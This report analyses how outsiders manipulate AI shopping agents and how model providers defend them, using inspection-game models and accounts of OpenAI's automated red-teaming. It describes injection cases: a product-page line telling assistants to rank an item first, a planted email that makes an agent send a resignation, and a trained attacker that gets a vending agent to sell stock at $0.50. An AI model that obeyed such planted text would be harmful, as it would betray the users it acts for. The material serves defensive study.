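# Manipulation of AI shopping agents and model providers' defences: is the arms race a stable equilibrium?

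## How AI shopping agents work and who tries to steer them

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches for products, compares them and, in some cases, pays for them on a person's behalf. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. The company that runs the agent connects the model to tools that let it query a search engine, open web pages, fill in forms and submit a payment. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which such an agent searches, chooses or pays. According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the 2026 holiday season was the first in which consumers had widely available assistants, such as Meta's Muse, that could handle the whole purchase.

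An AI shopping agent chooses what to buy based on what it reads, so anyone who writes that text has some influence over the choice. Sellers and criminals both have reasons to use that influence, and the companies that build the models have reasons to resist their attempts.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a quiet dehumidifier for a small flat, for no more than $200. The model receives this request along with standing instructions from the model provider, the company that trains and serves it. At this stage, the model's input usually contains no text written by outsiders.

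Outside text reaches the agent through search. The agent sends a query to a search engine, to a marketplace such as Amazon, or to a store's own product database. (Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to query many such databases, as LaMontagne explains in *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*.) The agent gets back a list of titles, short descriptions and prices. Sellers write the titles and descriptions, while the search engine or marketplace decides the order, and advertisers may pay for a place in it.

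The agent then opens some of the results, where outsiders control nearly all the content. The seller writes the product page, including the specifications. Reviews come from customers and anyone who can pass for one. Buying guides and forum threads may come from people with an undeclared interest in the product. Agents spend much of their time on pages like these. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month went to product and search pages, not to checkout.

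The model can choose a product without reading anything new. It weighs what it has already read and recommends an item or adds it to the cart. The user sees the chosen item, perhaps with a few alternatives and a short explanation, but rarely the pages the model read.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention firm, compares two ways that agents pay. Some use a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the store hands its checkout to the agent. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google's agent uses the Universal Commerce Protocol. Other agents, including Muse and Grok, operate the store's web pages as a person would, clicking through the cart and filling in the forms. These agents keep reading the seller's text until the order is complete, including warranty offers, delivery options and pre-ticked boxes. A protocol probably leaves less room for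 stray text at the checkout, but it does nothing about the product description that led the agent to choose the product.

Many purchases end with the user's approval. In ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele describes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The user can catch a wrong item or an inflated total at this step, but can't easily judge whether the agent chose the best product for the money, because that would mean repeating the search.

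### What each party wants

The user wants a suitable product at a fair price without spending an evening comparing options. The model provider needs users to trust the agent, but it also needs income, and these needs can conflict. Muse is free to use and costs more to run than a chatbot. Meta hopes to cover the cost with fees on the purchases Muse completes, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. A provider paid this way earns money when the agent buys something, even if it was a poor choice for the user.

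Advertising makes the conflict worse. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa whom LaMontagne interviewed, warns that AI platforms can accept money for product placement without having to tell the consumer why a product was recommended. How well an agent serves the shopper also depends heavily on who owns it. LaMontagne borrows a distinction from the economics paper *The Coasean Singularity?* between "bowling-shoe" and "bring-your-own" agents. A platform or retailer owns a bowling-shoe agent, lends it to the shopper and has an incentive to design it in its own favour. A bring-your-own agent belongs to the user, who takes it from store to store. The second kind suits the user better, but it takes more effort to set up and some stores may not work with it.

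Marketplaces and large retailers want shoppers' attention as well as their purchases, because selling advertising brings much bigger margins than selling goods. Banner ads are largely wasted on an agent that doesn't buy on impulse. According to Marketplace, Amazon has blocked Muse and similar agents, and Katherine Black of the consulting firm Kearney expects advertising aimed at bots to become something like an auction, in which sellers bid to be included or to offer the lowest price. Other retailers have let the agents in. Walmart has a partnership with Google's Gemini, and Target's customers can buy through ChatGPT, as Wahba reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

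Retailers also run their own agents. Practical Ecommerce's *The Race to Own AI Shopping* distinguishes outside platforms, which stand between the shopper and many merchants, from assistants on a single merchant's site. It points to designs and guardrails that Anthropic published in September 2026 for building these single-merchant assistants. A retailer that owns the agent can bias it directly, without having to trick it. This is a real problem for the buyer, but it is different from manipulation by outsiders.

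Sellers want the agent to pick their product. They have long tuned their pages to rank well in search engines, and generative engine optimization (GEO) extends this to language models by rewriting content so that a model ranks, cites or selects it more often. Plenty of GEO is honest. For example, a seller who adds the missing noise level to a dehumidifier's page helps both the agent and the buyer, and Forter advises stores to publish product data, prices and stock levels in a form that agents can parse. But the skill of finding out what influences a model is just as useful to a dishonest seller.

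Criminals can try to steer a shopping agent without having a product to sell. They may want it to pay a shop that does not exist, or to reveal the personal details it holds for its user.

Payment firms such as Visa, Mastercard and Stripe want more transactions, little fraud and certainty about who pays when something goes wrong. Formal rules now divide liability among banks, merchants and card networks, but Hedges says the parties are still negotiating whether and how those rules apply to agents.

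### Three kinds of manipulation

In this report, a manipulator is anyone who writes content to steer an agent against its user's interest, from an ordinary shopkeeper to an organised gang. The dehumidifier example will illustrate their methods.

A seller might add a line to a product page asking AI assistants to rank the product first. This planted instruction is an example of prompt injection, which means placing text in content an agent reads in order to make it follow the author's instructions instead of the user's. It can work because a language model takes in the provider's rules, the user's request and the seller's page as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part begins, and the model can learn to respect them, but nothing in the basic mechanism forces it to treat the page only as information.

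Or the seller might state that the machine runs at 35 decibels when it runs at 50. This false claim contains no instruction, and an agent that relies on it is doing its job properly, but with bad information.

Wording that is true but slanted is harder to identify as manipulation. Suppose a seller advertises that a dehumidifier collects "up to 12 litres a day", a figure from a test in a hot, very damp room. It collects far less in a cool flat. The claim is accurate, but the agent may still prefer this machine to a better one whose seller quoted a modest figure for ordinary conditions.

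Persuasive manipulation consists of false claims and slanted wording. Distinguishing it from prompt injection matters for defence because each method leaves different evidence. An order to an AI assistant looks out of place on a product page, so a careful reader can object to it from the text alone. Exposing the false decibel figure requires a measurement, or at least a second source. The 12-litre claim would pass a fact-check, and honest sellers write similar sentences every day, so a ban on such wording would also ban a good deal of normal advertising.

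Model providers use three main defences. The first is to train the model on many examples of web content that contains planted instructions, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. A model trained this way usually ignores such instructions, but it may still follow some.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scans content before it reaches the agent's model or the agent's actions before they take effect, and blocks or flags what looks suspicious. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate pages.

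The provider can also restrict the agent's powers, which limits the harm a deceived agent can do but does not improve its decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes two such restrictions. The agent pays without access to the user's actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check.

### How far agentic commerce has come

Figures on AI shopping vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Forter separates AI-referred traffic (people who click through to a store from an AI assistant), AI-influenced sales (purchases in which AI played any part) and agentic orders (purchases the agent itself placed). The first two are large or growing fast, but the number of agentic orders is tiny.

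On Cyber Monday, the online sales day after Thanksgiving weekend, AI-referred traffic to US retail sites was 91% higher than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Agent activity grew even faster. The security firm Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over the 45 days after the release of two consumer agents, Muse and Instinct, as Angelo reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026). Forter counted 197 times as many agentic orders in the holiday week as in the previous year's peak season. This growth started from a very low base, and AI assistants still made up less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in November, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites.

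Counts of completed orders are lower still. Agents made less than 1% of transactions over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday period, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026), and two other sets of figures put the share well below 0.1%. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) gives about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, or 0.016%. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, writes that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the long weekend. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so the agents' share by value was roughly 0.05%, or less if Stripe's total grew in the meantime.

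The services are live but still changing. OpenAI launched a feature named Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and had a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products by March 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The protocol behind Instant Checkout is still in use. Forter attributes 18% of agentic orders in the last week of November to ChatGPT through that protocol, and another 2% to Google through the Universal Commerce Protocol. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan. Muse leads with 53% of agentic orders on Forter's network, and its arrival coincided with a change in how agents buy. Agents placed 15% of their orders through stores' ordinary web pages in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. On those pages, the agent reads the seller's text throughout the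 purchase.

Shoppers' caution explains part of the low volume. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to make transactions for them. Some of that distrust is deserved even when nobody is manipulating the agents. In a Visa trial of 22 agents, only 57% of shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The technology is also new, and Stripe's head of economic research described it to the *New York Times* as three months old.

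Manipulators can influence more purchases than the ones agents make. According to Manic, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. This is consistent with *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026), which reports that 59% had told the National Retail Federation they planned to. Most of these shoppers placed their orders themselves, but a misleading listing can still reach them through the assistant's recommendation. They are valuable targets because, as Adobe found, visits from AI sources were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits. Theft through an agent's power to pay is a much smaller opportunity for now. With so few agentic orders, a quiet first season would be weak evidence about what happens once agents handle a tenth of all purchases.

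As more money is at stake, manipulators will change their methods and model providers will update their defences in response. The contest might reach a point where neither side gains by changing what it does. It might also continue indefinitely, with drawbacks that users are willing to accept, or one side might gain a growing advantage.

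## What a stable equilibrium would mean in this contest

The contest between manipulators and model providers could be stable in three senses: it could be at a rest point, be dynamically stable, or have bounded loss.

The contest is at a rest point if neither side would gain by changing what it does while the other carries on as before. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines it as a mutual best response, meaning that each side makes the choice that serves it best given what the other is doing.

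The contest is dynamically stable if behaviour returns to the rest point after a disturbance, such as a sudden rise in manipulation when someone discovers a new way to fool shopping agents. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable in this sense because it rolls back when nudged, whereas a pencil balanced on its tip is also at rest but falls over.

Bounded loss requires neither of these. The contest may go on for ever, with new attacks and defences every month, as long as losses stay low enough that people keep using agents. Shops, for example, stay open even though they have never settled their contest with shoplifters.

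An outcome can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, as a small game with invented numbers shows.

### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks on people who have a reason to break a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes applications such as tax auditing, fare evasion and arms control. In this contest, the inspector is a model provider, which can check a listing before its agent relies on it.

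Each seller either describes a product honestly or manipulates the agent. Honesty is the baseline, with a payoff of $0. A manipulation that the provider misses earns the seller an extra $10, and one that the provider catches costs the seller $40 because the seller loses the listing and its sales. The provider can inspect a listing for $1, and we assume for now that an inspection always exposes manipulation. Each manipulation that the provider misses costs it $20 in refunds and lost business. The seller and the provider choose at the same time.

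| | Provider inspects | Provider does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Seller manipulates | Seller −40, provider −1 | Seller +10, provider −20 |
| Seller is honest | Seller 0, provider −1 | Seller 0, provider 0 |

None of the four boxes is an equilibrium, because in each one either the sellers or the provider would do better by switching. If sellers manipulate, the provider wants to inspect. If the provider inspects, sellers prefer honesty. Once sellers are honest, each inspection wastes $1, so the provider stops inspecting and manipulation becomes profitable again.

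The only rest point is a mixed equilibrium, in which some sellers manipulate and the provider inspects some listings. Let x be the share of sellers who manipulate and y the share of listings that the provider inspects. An inspection costs the provider 1, while skipping it costs 20x on average. These are equal when x = 1/20, or 5%. A seller has nothing to gain or lose by manipulating when

10(1 − y) − 40y = 0,

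which gives y = 10/50, or 20%. So 5% of sellers manipulate, the provider inspects 20% of listings, and neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour.

Now suppose a caught seller loses $90 instead of $40. The share of listings the provider inspects falls by half, to 10%, but 5% of sellers still manipulate. The heavier penalty lets the provider inspect less before sellers are tempted again. The manipulation rate doesn't change because 5% is the rate at which an inspection pays for itself, and that break-even rate depends only on the provider's costs. This result is the puzzle that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out to solve in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

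Cheaper inspection reduces manipulation. An inspection that costs $0.20 breaks even when 1% of sellers manipulate (0.2/20), so the equilibrium rate falls to that level.

| | Sellers who manipulate | Listings the provider inspects | Listings with a missed manipulation | Provider's average cost per listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5% | 20% | 4% | $1.00 |
| Caught seller loses $90 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% | $1.00 |
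| Inspection costs $0.20 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% | $0.20 |

The heavier penalty leaves users slightly worse off, since the provider misses more manipulations when it inspects less. Users would gain more if the provider lost more from each missed manipulation. If that loss were $80 instead of $20, inspection would pay for itself at a manipulation rate of 1/80, or 1.25%. Who bears the loss therefore affects how much manipulation there is.

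### Why the two rates circle

The calculation gives the rest point, but whether the two sides would reach it depends on how they adjust. A common model of adjustment is replicator dynamics, in which behaviour that does better than average becomes more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way this can happen. Each player looks at another player chosen at random and may copy them if that player did better in the last round. Copying is more likely when the difference is larger.

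Ishikawa and Fontanari derive the replicator equations for the inspection game. With the numbers above, equally large populations of sellers and inspectors, and a suitable unit of time, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10 − 50y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(20x − 1).

The last bracket in each line is the average advantage of manipulating over being honest, or of inspecting over not inspecting. Manipulation therefore spreads when the provider inspects fewer than 20% of listings, and inspection spreads when more than 5% of sellers manipulate.

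Suppose a new trick pushes manipulation up to 15% while inspection is still at 20%. Inspection is now well worth doing, so it increases, and manipulation begins to fall. Inspection reaches about 29% as manipulation drops back through 5%. That is more than enough inspection to deter sellers, so manipulation keeps falling, to about 0.8%. By then most inspections find nothing and the provider is cutting back. Inspection falls to about 13%, manipulation rises again, and both rates return to where they started, after which the cycle repeats.

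Ishikawa and Fontanari show that these paths are closed loops around the mixed equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore a rest point but is not dynamically stable. Like a pendulum without friction, the system can stay at rest, but once pushed it swings for ever. A second shock would move it to a different loop, perhaps a wider one, and nothing in the equations would bring it back.

The average manipulation rate over a full loop is exactly 5%, so the penalty does not affect the average either, but it can affect the peak. If the original game is at its rest point and the caught seller's loss rises to $90 overnight, then under the same equations manipulation first falls to about 0.05%. The provider then stops most of its inspections, and manipulation later climbs to about 28%. The exact figures depend on how fast each side adjusts. Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same effect in their example,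 where a very large penalty pushes the peak crime rate close to 100%.

Cycling also occurs under learning rules other than the replicator equations. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a broad family of learning algorithms playing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Almost every path kept returning close to its starting point instead of settling. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to games in general, using the same family of algorithms, which favour whatever has worked best so far while keeping some variety. It proved that a mixed equilibrium never attracts the players back after a disturbance. Only a strict equilibrium does, meaning one in which each player would do worse by switching to any other choice. The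 paper also cites work on zero-sum games showing that players who adjust in separate steps, as real companies do, move steadily away from the equilibrium.

The cycle can disappear if the two sides adjust differently. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a single inspector sees the current crime rate and immediately makes the best response to it, while the population adapts gradually. The mixed equilibrium is then stable. A provider that reacts quickly could perhaps damp the swings in the same way, but it would have to know the current manipulation rate, including the successful manipulation that, by its nature, the provider fails to detect.

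A dynamically stable equilibrium can also be a bad one. If an inspection costs $25, the provider would rather lose $20 than inspect, so it never inspects and every seller manipulates. This equilibrium is strict, so the contest returns to it after any small disturbance, and users would be foolish to delegate anything. Defences that work can also leave little of value. In the platform-creator game in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), for example, conventional defences can bring the contest close to an inert outcome.

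Chance also matters when the populations are small. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied one another, and chance eventually pushed them off the loop until everyone on each side was doing the same thing. Crime usually died out if the penalty was very large or barely exceeded the gain from crime, while penalties in between carried the greatest risk that everyone would turn to crime. When inspectors were very scarce, the starting crime rate decided the outcome, and a low one was worse. If it was below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile, inspectors stopped inspecting and everyone then turned to crime.

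These endings are permanent only because the simulated players can do nothing except copy each other. Once nobody inspects, there is no inspector left to copy. A real provider can start inspecting again at any time, and a real seller can think of cheating without seeing anyone else do it. The early phase of the simulation is more plausible. A provider that sees little manipulation in a young market may cut its inspections just before manipulation becomes worthwhile.

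### When delegating still pays

Users don't need the contest to settle. They need to come out ahead on average. Let b be the benefit of delegating a purchase, mainly the time saved, let s be the chance that someone successfully manipulates the purchase, and let L be what the user loses when that happens. Delegating pays as long as

b > s × L.

If the benefit is $6 and the loss is $80, s must stay below 6/80, or 7.5%.

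In the original inspection game, about 4% of listings contain a manipulation that the provider has missed. If the agent picked among listings at random, the expected loss would be about $3.20 per purchase, well under the $6 benefit. But sellers manipulate in order to be picked. If a manipulated listing is twice as likely to be chosen as an honest one, and the provider removes those it catches, s rises to about 7.8% and the expected loss to $6.21. Delegating then no longer pays, although the share of dishonest sellers is the same. The condition has to use the share of purchases that go wrong, because a survey of listings could look reassuring while users were losing money.

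Cycles complicate the condition further. On the loop described earlier, with the agent again choosing at random, the expected loss still averages $3.20. But at the peak, 15% of sellers manipulate and the provider inspects only 20% of listings, so 12% of listings mislead the agent and the expected loss rises to $9.60. Users who can wait out the bad months are better off with the agent in the long run, but those who leave at the peak may never come back. For them, the loss has to stay within bounds at the peak as well as on average.

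The size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. Slanted wording that makes a user overpay by $15 would cancel the $6 benefit if it succeeded in 40% of purchases, whereas a $600 theft would do so at only 1%. If the slanted wording succeeds in 10% of purchases and the theft in 0.5%, the combined expected loss is $4.50 per purchase, so the agent is still worth using. A limit on what the agent can spend can therefore help contain losses.

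People could keep using shopping agents even after the expected loss exceeds the benefit, because they may not realise that an agent was manipulated. A user whose money is stolen knows about it, but one whose dehumidifier is louder than advertised may blame the manufacturer, and one who bought the second-best machine will probably never find out. When manipulation is subtle, continued use is therefore weak evidence that losses are bounded.

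### Who moves first

So far the seller and the provider have chosen at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, treats this as a natural model for a defender that deploys its protections before the attacker acts.

The provider does much better in the inspection game if it commits first. Suppose it announces that it will inspect a random 20% of listings, or slightly more, and sellers believe it. Manipulation then gains them nothing, so they stay honest. The provider pays $0.20 per listing for inspections and misses no manipulation, whereas its average cost in the simultaneous game was $1. Von Stengel proves that, in general, the inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the simultaneous game, but the other side now obeys the rule.

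Penalties also become useful, but only if the provider can commit to an inspection rate. If a caught seller loses $90, a credible commitment to inspect 10% of listings is enough to keep sellers honest, and the provider's cost falls to $0.10 per listing.

The hard part for the provider is binding itself to keep inspecting. Once every seller is honest, it can save $0.20 per listing by dropping its inspections, and sellers know this. To make the commitment credible, von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. An independent auditor might serve the same purpose. Even then, the inspection budget has to last. In von Stengel's longer version of the game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over many periods, and the other side can count them. The inspectee obeys the rule while any inspections remain, then breaks it at every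 opportunity.

The provider also has to commit to inspecting listings at random. If it always inspected the same 20%, sellers of the other 80% would be free to cheat. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a family of Stackelberg games, used in security planning, in which the attacker picks a target knowing the odds that the defender will guard each one. A provider could set different odds for different products. If manipulation earned $40 on an expensive appliance and getting caught still cost $40, the provider would have to inspect half of those listings.

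Most defences of shopping agents, such as trained models and filters, treat the same page in much the same way each time rather than inspecting pages at random. If the defender moves first, an attacker who can test the defence can therefore learn which pages get through and design pages accordingly.

Which side moves first is also not always clear. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates less often leads, meaning it in effect moves first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, the filter leads, and spammers write their emails to get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to predict how the filter will react to what they send.

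Model providers probably both lead and follow. Retraining a large model takes longer than editing a product page, so the provider leads with its model and sellers respond. The provider can change a filter within hours, so it can also follow. Zrnic and colleagues found that with logistic regression, a standard classification method, both the company and the people trying to influence its decisions did better when the company followed. Their proof concerns people who alter measurable features to get a better score, so it may not apply to a criminal looking for one instruction that works.

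### Equilibrium claims for language models

Some researchers have applied these ideas directly to language models, mostly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. In *MAGIC* (2026), an attacking model writes prompts and a defending model answers them. At the equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely, but this result does not show that training reaches the equilibrium.

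*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) instead treats the defender as the leader. In each round the model commits to a response, and the attacker reads it before choosing the next prompt. There are too many possible prompts to solve the whole game, so Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium, which holds when the current prompt fails and the average success rate of similar prompts is also close to zero. If the current prompt fails but many similar ones would work, the defender has only been lucky, and they call this situation fragile safety.

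One defence tries to turn fragile safety into a local equilibrium. It simulates attacks, stores the prompts that worked and blocks new prompts with similar meanings. In tests on DeepSeek-V3, an automated attacker that concentrated on the most promising lines of attack succeeded an average of 79 times in 200 attempts without the defence and 39 times with it. On Llama-3.1-70B, successes fell only from 34 to 27 in 100 attempts.

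Halving the number of successful attacks is useful, but the attacker still had profitable moves. It succeeded against the defended DeepSeek-V3 in 10% of attempts when it had 50 tries, 18% with 100 and 20% with 200. The defence may have made the region around each known attack safe while the attacker found other attacks elsewhere. Han and Zhu also point to a plot in which the remaining jailbreaks appear as scattered points instead of dense clusters. That fits their account, but removing many of the points would thin out the plot even if their account were wrong.

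The payoffs in Han and Zhu's game also make safety look easier than it is. The defender loses 1 if a jailbreak succeeds and 0 otherwise, so refusing a harmless request carries no penalty. A model that refused everything would be in perfect equilibrium. The equivalent shopping agent would never open a product page, so it would be useless to its user.

### What the models leave out

The inspection game assumes that inspecting a manipulated listing always exposes the manipulation. Suppose instead that it does so only half the time. To keep sellers indifferent, the provider must inspect 40% of listings, and 10% of sellers manipulate. About 8% of listings then contain a missed manipulation, which is already above the 7.5% limit even if the agent chooses at random. If inspections expose less than 20% of manipulations, sellers profit from cheating however many listings the provider inspects. At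 15%, for example, the provider inspects every listing because each inspection still saves more than it costs, and every seller manipulates anyway. This outcome is a strict equilibrium, so it is dynamically stable.

A new attack that inspectors don't recognise lowers the detection rate, which moves the rest point itself. Replicator dynamics cannot represent the arrival of such an attack, because players who only copy one another never adopt a strategy that nobody is using yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other rules that do let players take up an absent strategy, but these players need to know the full list of strategies and the payoff of each. Nobody has such a list for web text. Separate theorems address whether providers can find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones.

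Both sides also have to learn things that the game treats as known. Sellers don't know the inspection rate, so they have to guess it from who gets caught. The provider sees only the manipulations it catches, so it can mistake a successful new attack for a fall in cheating. Zhu notes that models in which all players know each other's payoffs are unsuited to deception, which has to be modelled as a game of incomplete information. Inspection can also flag honest sellers, and a provider that removes too many of them reduces the benefit b for its users.

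The sellers in the game don't compete with one another, either. In a real market, a manipulated listing takes sales from honest sellers, so an honest seller's payoff may fall below 0 when cheating is common, and the extra $10 from cheating may shrink when everyone cheats. Penalties also differ between sellers. An established shop may lose years of reviews if caught, while a criminal who can easily open another shop might lose only $2. To deter sellers like the criminal, the provider would have to inspect 83% of their listings.

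Finally, both sides are getting better tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which studies cyberattacks on the financial system, criticises models that hold the abilities of attacker and defender fixed. Its own model lets both grow through investment, and it finds that an attacker's advantage in the worst, system-wide cases compounds over time. The inspection game cannot produce that result because it fixes the cost of an inspection and its chance of success. In a shopping market, better AI could both make inspection cheaper and make manipulation harder to detect. The equilibrium would then keep moving while both sides were still adjusting to the previous one.

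## How providers find and repair weaknesses

In the inspection game, the odds of detecting a manipulation stay the same throughout, but a real provider can improve them by attacking its own agent and repairing the weaknesses it finds before a manipulator finds them. This practice is known as red-teaming. The strongest argument that defence can keep pace with attack is that a provider can now automate red-teaming and do far more of it than most outsiders could.

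### OpenAI's hardening loop

OpenAI's Atlas web browser has an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent after finding a new class of prompt injection through automated tests of its own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process behind the update.

OpenAI first trained a language model, the attacker, to write prompt injections. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI chose this method partly because a serious attack, such as one that ends in a bank transfer, can take many steps, and it may be clear only at the end whether the attack worked.

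Before it settles on an attack, the attacker tests drafts in a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the draft during a task, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result would. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, then tests again, repeating this several times.

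Some of the resulting attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then retrains the agent against the attacker's strongest attacks, concentrating on those that currently succeed. It released the retrained model to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, and adjusts its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique inside the loop and work on a repair.

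A provider has two large advantages in this work: inside access and more computing power than most sellers could match. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which the company does not disclose to outside users, and the company knows how its own defences work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip.

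Even so, OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to the scams that people face online. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. In the terms used earlier, the company is aiming for bounded loss and does not expect the contest to end. The December post explains how the loop works but gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot judge how effective it is.

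### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed collection of attacks makes a poor training set because a model can learn to resist every attack in it and still fall to an adaptive attack, which its author revises in response to how the defence behaves. To avoid this problem, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used self-play, which trains the attacker and its opponents at the same time. OpenAI published the work in July 2026 as *GPT-Red*, which is also the name of the resulting attacker.

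Each round of self-play begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and a point in the task where outside text reaches the defender. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outsider. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It sometimes sees the defender's full response, often along with how likely the defender was to write each word, so it can learn when a failed draft came close.

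Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not control, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. If the attack passes the checks, the defender encounters the planted text while working on its task. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and completes the original task. Training then updates both models.

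In Han and Zhu's game, a model that refused everything would be in perfect equilibrium. Rewarding the defender for finishing the task fixes this flaw, because a defender that refused to read web pages would do badly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the web page that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-5.6 became more robust with no loss of normal capabilities, and that the company also tested for needless refusals.

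In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose and fell as the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. This resembles the cycling in the inspection game, except that both sides improved overall. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training climbed fairly steadily and ended higher than that of defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn.

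Early runs with one defender often went wrong because the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

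To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public red-teaming competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human competitors found one in 13%. Part of the gap comes from testing drafts on the defender. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since humans may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss.

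GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This agent worked for the seller, but a shopping agent that reads messages from strangers and can spend money is similarly exposed.

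### How far failures have fallen

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 (released as Sol, Terra and Luna), and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on previous models. In its tests, OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, which a user types into the chat, from indirect attacks, which sit in content that the agent reads, such as an instruction planted on a product page.

Direct attacks now rarely work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol.

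Indirect attacks were more successful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The rate fell to 0.21% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Attack success, earlier model | Attack success, later model |
|---|---|---|
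| Known attacks through connected apps | GPT-5.1: 35.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | GPT-5.1: 57.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 9.0% |
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
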